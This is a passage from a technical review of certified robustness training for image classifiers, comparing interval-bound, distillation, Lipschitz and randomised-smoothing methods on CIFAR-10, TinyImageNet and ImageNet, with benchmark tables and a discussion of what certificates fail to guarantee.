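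At 8/255, where N-FGSM does not collapse, the bounds add less than a percentage point, and ten-step PGD does better. At 16/255 and 24/255 on CIFAR-10, the bounds prevent N-FGSM from collapsing, and interval training without an attack has the highest accuracy. Its lead over ten-step PGD is clear only at 24/255, since the error margins overlap at 16/255. Almost all of the interval-trained network's robustness is also provable, with intervals certifying 16.56% of test images at 24/255.

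These accuracies are low in absolute terms. A network that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would classify 10% of the test images correctly under any attack, and five-step PGD barely exceeds 10% at 24/255. On CIFAR-100, the bounds again prevent the collapse, but both PGD baselines do better, which De Palma and colleagues attribute to the larger number of classes.

Network depth also affects the results. On the 18-layer network at a radius of 24/255, Exp-IBP, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs outperformed five-step PGD on CIFAR-10 when tuned for AutoAttack, but the same settings greatly reduced robustness at 12/255. On SVHN, where N-FGSM never collapsed, ForwAbs gave small gains, while MTL-IBP seemed to make training less stable at the largest radius. ELLE, a penalty that encourages the loss to be locally linear, was no better than the bound-based methods on CIFAR-10 from 20/255 upwards, but clearly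 better on CIFAR-100 at every radius.

Training with Exp-IBP or MTL-IBP took slightly less time than five-step PGD, and ForwAbs took only slightly longer than N-FGSM alone. In all these experiments, tighter intervals came with lower clean accuracy.

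## How large the remaining gap is, 2024 to 2026

The groups that developed the mixed losses tuned their own methods but mostly copied the results of older methods from earlier papers. Those results came from the older methods' original settings, so part of the newer methods' lead may come from better tuning. Between 2024 and 2026, two groups re-evaluated the methods under equal conditions. In 2026, two papers also tried to raise certified accuracy using adversarially trained networks.

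### The same tuning for every method

In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao and colleagues put the main certified training methods into one software library and tuned each of them. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) that Mao's team tried a grid of settings for each benchmark, up to 250 in all, and chose among them by certified accuracy. Almost every method did better than in its original paper, and the newer methods' lead over the older ones shrank.

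MTL-IBP's advantage over plain interval training in certified accuracy shrank when both were tuned in the same way, by an amount that depended on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it fell from the published 10.4 points to 8.4. On TinyImageNet at 1/255 it fell from 8.2 points to 7.9, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 0.5 to 0.1. Most of the progress at small radii was therefore real, while at 8/255 even the published results showed almost none.

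*CTBench* also found that certified networks share many mistakes. If different methods fail on the same images, combining them would not help much.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Mao and colleagues gave up some clean accuracy by selecting for certified accuracy. Their MTL-IBP network at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 64.41%, compared with 63.24% in the original paper, but its clean accuracy is 78.82% instead of 80.11%. Neither network is better on both measures, so the ranking of two methods can depend on which network each group chose to publish.

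Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that no other network of that method dominates. Along the front, higher clean accuracy always comes with lower certified accuracy.

To find the front of each method, they search its settings automatically:

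1. A statistical model predicts clean and certified accuracy from the networks trained so far and proposes the next settings.
2. The search trains a network with these settings and estimates its certified accuracy with intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, which need little computation.
3. After 100 networks the run ends. Two more runs with different random seeds follow, which makes 300 trials per method and benchmark.
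4. α,β-CROWN verifies the networks on the combined front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Where several networks are almost identical, it verifies only one.

The model selects the settings with the largest expected increase in the area that the front dominates. Suppose the front consists of one network with 80.15% clean and 64.44% certified accuracy, and we measure the area from 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy. A second network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy would add a strip 1.81 points wide and 24.11 points high, or about 44 square points. A network worse than the first on both measures would add no area.

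The search also covers settings that earlier groups had usually fixed, such as the optimiser, the length of the warm-up on clean images and the training radius. The table compares the search's results with CTBench's. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks per method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Data and ε | Method | CTBench: clean | CTBench: certified | Pareto search: clean | Pareto search: certified |
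|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
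| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 40.61% | 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

At 8/255, the combined front includes networks from all four methods. Plain interval training, the oldest method, produced the network with the highest certified accuracy at this radius among the Pareto search's networks in the table, although the MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is three points higher. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training reached 94.00%, slightly more than any of the newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

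At small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. However, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, now closes more than half the gap in certified accuracy between interval training and MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A well-tuned linear bound can therefore provide much of the gain that seemed to come from mixing in attacks.

The older methods' gains come partly from the weight κ on the clean loss. Gowal and colleagues lowered it gradually during training, but later groups dropped this step as unnecessary. In the new search, κ was among the settings that mattered most for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, and the best interval-trained networks were trained on the clean loss for longer than those in earlier work.

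The search ranks networks by bounds that are quick to compute, but the final ranking comes from α,β-CROWN. At 8/255 the two rankings agree closely (rank correlations of 0.84 to 1.00, where 1 means identical order). For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation on the front is only 0.33, so the search may have passed over networks that would have ranked higher under a strong verifier. The search also trains each network only once, so some may be on the front only because of a lucky random seed. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most half a point, and they treat smaller differences as insignificant.

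### Test images and verification time

CTBench and the Pareto search both tune on the test images, as is common. To measure how much this inflates the results, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The fronts tuned on test images dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Published accuracies therefore overstate how well these methods do on new images.

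De Palma and colleagues had seen hardly any loss when they chose α on held-out images, but α was only one setting, and a search over a dozen settings and 300 networks has many more chances to fit the test set. Some of the difference may also come from training on fewer images, since the tuning images were taken from the training set.

Strong verification is also slow. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the networks on the front at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. A 100-second limit cut these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts unchanged. (Kaulen and colleagues describe the reduction as more than an order of magnitude, but the factors are about six and seven.) Most of the extra time evidently went into images that the verifier could not settle anyway. Kaulen and colleagues recommend developing networks that a fast verifier can handle,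 instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images.

### Learning from a network that verifiers cannot handle

Adversarially trained networks have better clean accuracy than certified ones and resist attacks better, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about their robustness. De Palma uses them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Defensive distillation used the same idea and failed against better attacks, but De Palma's method also includes interval bounds in the student's training loss and checks the student with a verifier after training.

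Teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture. The student imitates the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's feature i for the unperturbed image, aᵢ the student's feature at the point an attack has found, and lᵢ and uᵢ the interval bounds on the student's feature over the whole box. The method, CC-Dist, moves both bounds towards the attack's value:

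pᵢ = (1 − α) · aᵢ + α · lᵢ

qᵢ = (1 − α) · aᵢ + α · uᵢ

and adds a penalty for their distance from the teacher:

R = Σ max( (pᵢ − tᵢ)², (qᵢ − tᵢ)² ).

The training loss is the CC-IBP loss plus β · R, with the same α in both parts and β equal to 5 divided by the number of features. At α = 0, R measures only how far the attack moves the student's features away from the teacher's. At α = 1, R is a sound upper bound on how far any allowed perturbation can move them.

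In the toy network, the features are the two hidden units. Suppose ε = 1, the teacher's features at (0, 0) are both zero, and the attack ends at (1, 1), where the student's features are 2 and 0. The interval bounds for each feature are 0 and 2. At α = 0, R is 4, which is also the true worst case. At α = 0.5, p is (1, 0) and q is (2, 1), so R = 4 + 1 = 5. At α = 1, R is 8, because the interval bounds again allow both features to be 2 at once.

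De Palma trained each network six times, with and without the teacher. The table gives the averages.

| Data and ε | Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
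| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

At the small radii, the teacher raised certified accuracy by between half a point and about one point, and clean accuracy by roughly two points. At 8/255, only clean accuracy improved by more than the variation between runs. Teachers also improved SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R at the small radii, mostly in clean accuracy and resistance to attacks. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results, so the student benefits from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

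### The price of a proof

The teacher and student share an architecture and a data set, so comparing them gives an estimate of how much performance is lost by making robustness provable. Running branch and bound on the teachers takes so long that De Palma limited the certified figures to the first 500 test images.

| Data and ε | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified (500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
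| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

The 500 images do not always represent the full test set. The ImageNet student certifies 5.6% of them but 13.96% of the whole test set, and the TinyImageNet student certifies 32.6% of them but 27.88% overall. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the difference between teacher and student on CIFAR-10.

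At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only five points lower. Most of the clean images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not are ones the teacher would misclassify under attack. The teacher classifies 36.5% of the test images correctly only when they are not attacked, compared with 18.3% for the student.

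The value of the proof therefore depends on the attacks one expects. The teacher is much more accurate without attacks, and it still leads by five points with AutoAttack applied to every input. The student is the safer choice only if stronger attacks could push the teacher's accuracy below 35.5%, the share of test images for which the student has a proof. Nobody can rule this out, because the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and 41.6%, whereas the student's is known to within little more than a point.

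Less accuracy is lost in exchange for a proof at 2/255, where the student loses 6.7 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Its certified accuracy is still about six points below its accuracy under attack. The images that account for this gap may be robust even though the verifier cannot prove it, or they may be vulnerable to attacks that AutoAttack misses.

### Distilling probabilities instead of features

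Melis and colleagues published a simpler distillation method, AD-CERT, in the same year. Their student imitates the teacher's class probabilities, and the interval bounds stay in a separate term:

(1 − α) · KL( P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x + δ) ) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and δ is the perturbation that PGD finds. The formula resembles the one for MTL-IBP, except that the teacher's probabilities for the clean image replace the correct label.

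With a correct label, the attack term keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes for a larger margin, whereas with a teacher the best margin is finite. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. In the toy network at ε = 1, the margin at the attack's point is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. The push on the margin is proportional to the gap between this probability and the target probability, which is 0.18 with a label and 0.08 with the teacher. With the teacher, the push reverses once the margin exceeds 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that using a teacher makes the training objective smoother.

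To inherit a teacher's robustness, a student network evidently has to match the teacher under attack. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities for clean images, without interval bounds, had higher clean accuracy, but their accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 0.52%, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. A student trained with perturbed inputs kept 41.64% under AutoAttack.

On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08% and a clean accuracy of 79.21% at 2/255, and 35.84% and 53.69% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet it reached 28.19% and 40.06%. Its certified accuracy at 8/255 is the best for a ReLU network in any of these studies, but it is less than one percentage point above the 34.97% that Shi and colleagues reached with plain intervals in 2021.

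Melis and colleagues report 65.20% certified accuracy for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist in a direct comparison at 2/255. However, they ran CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, so the comparison has the weakness that CTBench was designed to remove. In De Palma's own experiments, CC-Dist reached 64.60% certified accuracy and 81.55% clean accuracy on a single network. The published results therefore suggest a trade-off, with certified accuracy 0.6 points higher for AD-CERT and clean accuracy over two points higher for CC-Dist.

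Tuning may matter as much as distillation. Without distillation, the Pareto search found a SABR network at 2/255 with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist on both. On TinyImageNet, its MTL-IBP network reaches 30.67% certified accuracy, about 2.5 points more than either distillation method, but CC-Dist's clean accuracy is four points higher. The studies used somewhat different verifiers and time limits. None of them combined a teacher with a full search, so it is unclear how much distillation would add to a well-tuned method.

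### Lipschitz networks

Other methods obtain certificates without relaxing each ReLU. One limits how fast the network's outputs can change with its input. A network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if no score can change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. Within the ε-box, the correct class's score can then fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε proves robustness, and checking it takes one forward pass.

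The toy network's rival score can change by up to 2ε, so we must first halve both scores, which leaves the classification unchanged. The margin at (0, 0) is then 1.75, and the rule certifies a radius of 0.875, the same as interval bounds. The true radius is twice as large, because the rule also allows for a fall in the correct class's score, which is constant in the toy network.

In practice, researchers build such networks from special layers that cannot exceed the limit, so training never has to tighten a bound. The best known for the ε-box is SortNet. De Palma lists its results alongside those of ReLU networks:

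| Data and ε | SortNet: clean | SortNet: certified | CC-Dist: clean | CC-Dist: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% | 18.18% | 43.78% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet (64 × 64), 1/255 | 14.79% | 9.54% | 28.17% | 13.96% |

SortNet is far behind the ReLU networks at the small radii but almost five points ahead in certified accuracy at 8/255, with nearly the same clean accuracy. The limit ReLU networks have met at 8/255 therefore doesn't apply to certified classification in general. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental weakness at that radius and proposes trying distillation on Lipschitz networks.

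### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does without bounds on the network altogether. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the class that wins the most votes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower confidence bound on the winner's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the shares come from samples, the certificate holds only with high probability, and it applies to the vote, not to the original network's single answer.

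This radius is a Euclidean distance, the length of the whole perturbation. For the toy network at (0, 0) with σ = 1, about 95.5% of noisy copies are classified correctly. The radius computed from the exact shares is 1.69, slightly below the distance of 1.75 at which the original network's answer changes. But the largest ε-box that fits inside a circle of radius 1.69 has ε = 1.69/√2 ≈ 1.20.

This conversion requires a much larger Euclidean radius in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corner of the box is √3072 (about 55) times as far from the centre as the middle of a side, which is at distance ε. To cover the box at 8/255, a Euclidean certificate needs a radius of 1.74, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if the network gives all of 100,000 noisy copies the same label, a 99.9% confidence bound limits the radius to about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. σ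 would therefore have to be at least 0.46, almost half the range from black to white, and the network would have to classify the image correctly despite that noise. At 2/255, a radius of 0.43 is enough, and σ can be as low as about 0.11.

Smoothing works with almost any architecture because it needs only the network's outputs. It requires many evaluations per image, but they can run in parallel. Cullen and colleagues add that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller regions. Certified accuracies from smoothing and interval training cannot be ranked together because they describe robustness to different sets of perturbations.

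### How large the networks are

The networks used in certified training have not grown in step with those in the rest of machine learning. The standard test network in 2026 has seven layers and, on CIFAR-10, about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million weights. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained with interval bounds in 2018 had as many hidden units.

A larger network would not obviously help. When Kaulen and colleagues also ran their search at 2/255 with twice as many filters in each convolutional layer, the wider network gave very good trade-offs. But the standard network still supplied more than half of SABR's combined front, and one or two even smaller networks appeared on the fronts of other methods. The limit of 300 seconds per image in this experiment may have favoured networks that are easier to verify.

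ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels is the hardest data set in these studies. Certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 has risen from 6.13% in 2018 to about 14% with CC-Dist, but the network still misclassifies more than 70% of unperturbed images. Training takes about four days on one graphics card, and verification takes about twelve.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, appeared in the 2025 verification competition only as image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 weights. De Palma expects text to bring its own difficulties. One is the ε-box, which allows slight shifts in every coordinate, whereas a small change to a sentence replaces, adds or removes words. Cullen and colleagues point to certificates based on edit distance, the number of such word changes, as one alternative.

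### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their main objection is that a certificate shows only that the network's answer is constant in a region, and the answer may be wrong. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer has a certificate everywhere. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because researchers know the correct labels of the test images, but those labels aren't available for the inputs to a deployed system.

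The toy network shows how this could help an attacker. Suppose the attacker moves an input from (0, 0) to (4, 0). The margin there is −4.5, and the network's wrong answer is robust up to a radius of 2.25. The attacked input thus has a larger certificate than the original, whose radius is 1.75.

That attack needed a change of 4, however. If an attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, and the input that arrives has a certificate of radius ε, then the original input lies inside the certified box. The network therefore gives both inputs the same answer, although the certificate does not show whether an attack took place. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the limit. Their objection applies to attackers who exceed it, and to inputs that the network would have misclassified anyway.

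Researchers chose the limit of 8/255 per colour value for convenience, and attackers can exceed it. The limit excludes an image in which a single colour value changes by 9/255, but allows images in which all 3,072 values change by 8/255. Rotating an image slightly or shifting it by one pixel usually exceeds the limit too, although people barely notice either change. Certificates of this kind also don't cover backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, or model theft. De Palma adds that high certified accuracy on test images may not carry over to data from a very different source.

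Publishing certificates can help an attacker, because they show where no adversarial example exists. An attacker who learns that the toy network has a certificate of radius 1.17 at (0, 0) can start searching just beyond that radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

They also respond to two possible objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other security measures, which could leave a system less safe than before. The second is that researchers write for specialists and need not worry about how the public understands them. They reply that specialists also have to explain a system's limits to the people who decide whether to use it. Both replies concern how people use certificates and do not dispute the mathematics. A user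 who knows the radius, the type of perturbation and the clean accuracy would not be misled in this way.

Verification time is another practical obstacle. De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to check each input as it arrives. This matters most at small radii, where the best networks depend on branch and bound for their certificates. At 8/255, interval bounds certified almost as many images as branch and bound for a CC-IBP network. A system could check those bounds on every input with little extra computation, but that network misclassifies almost half of unperturbed images.
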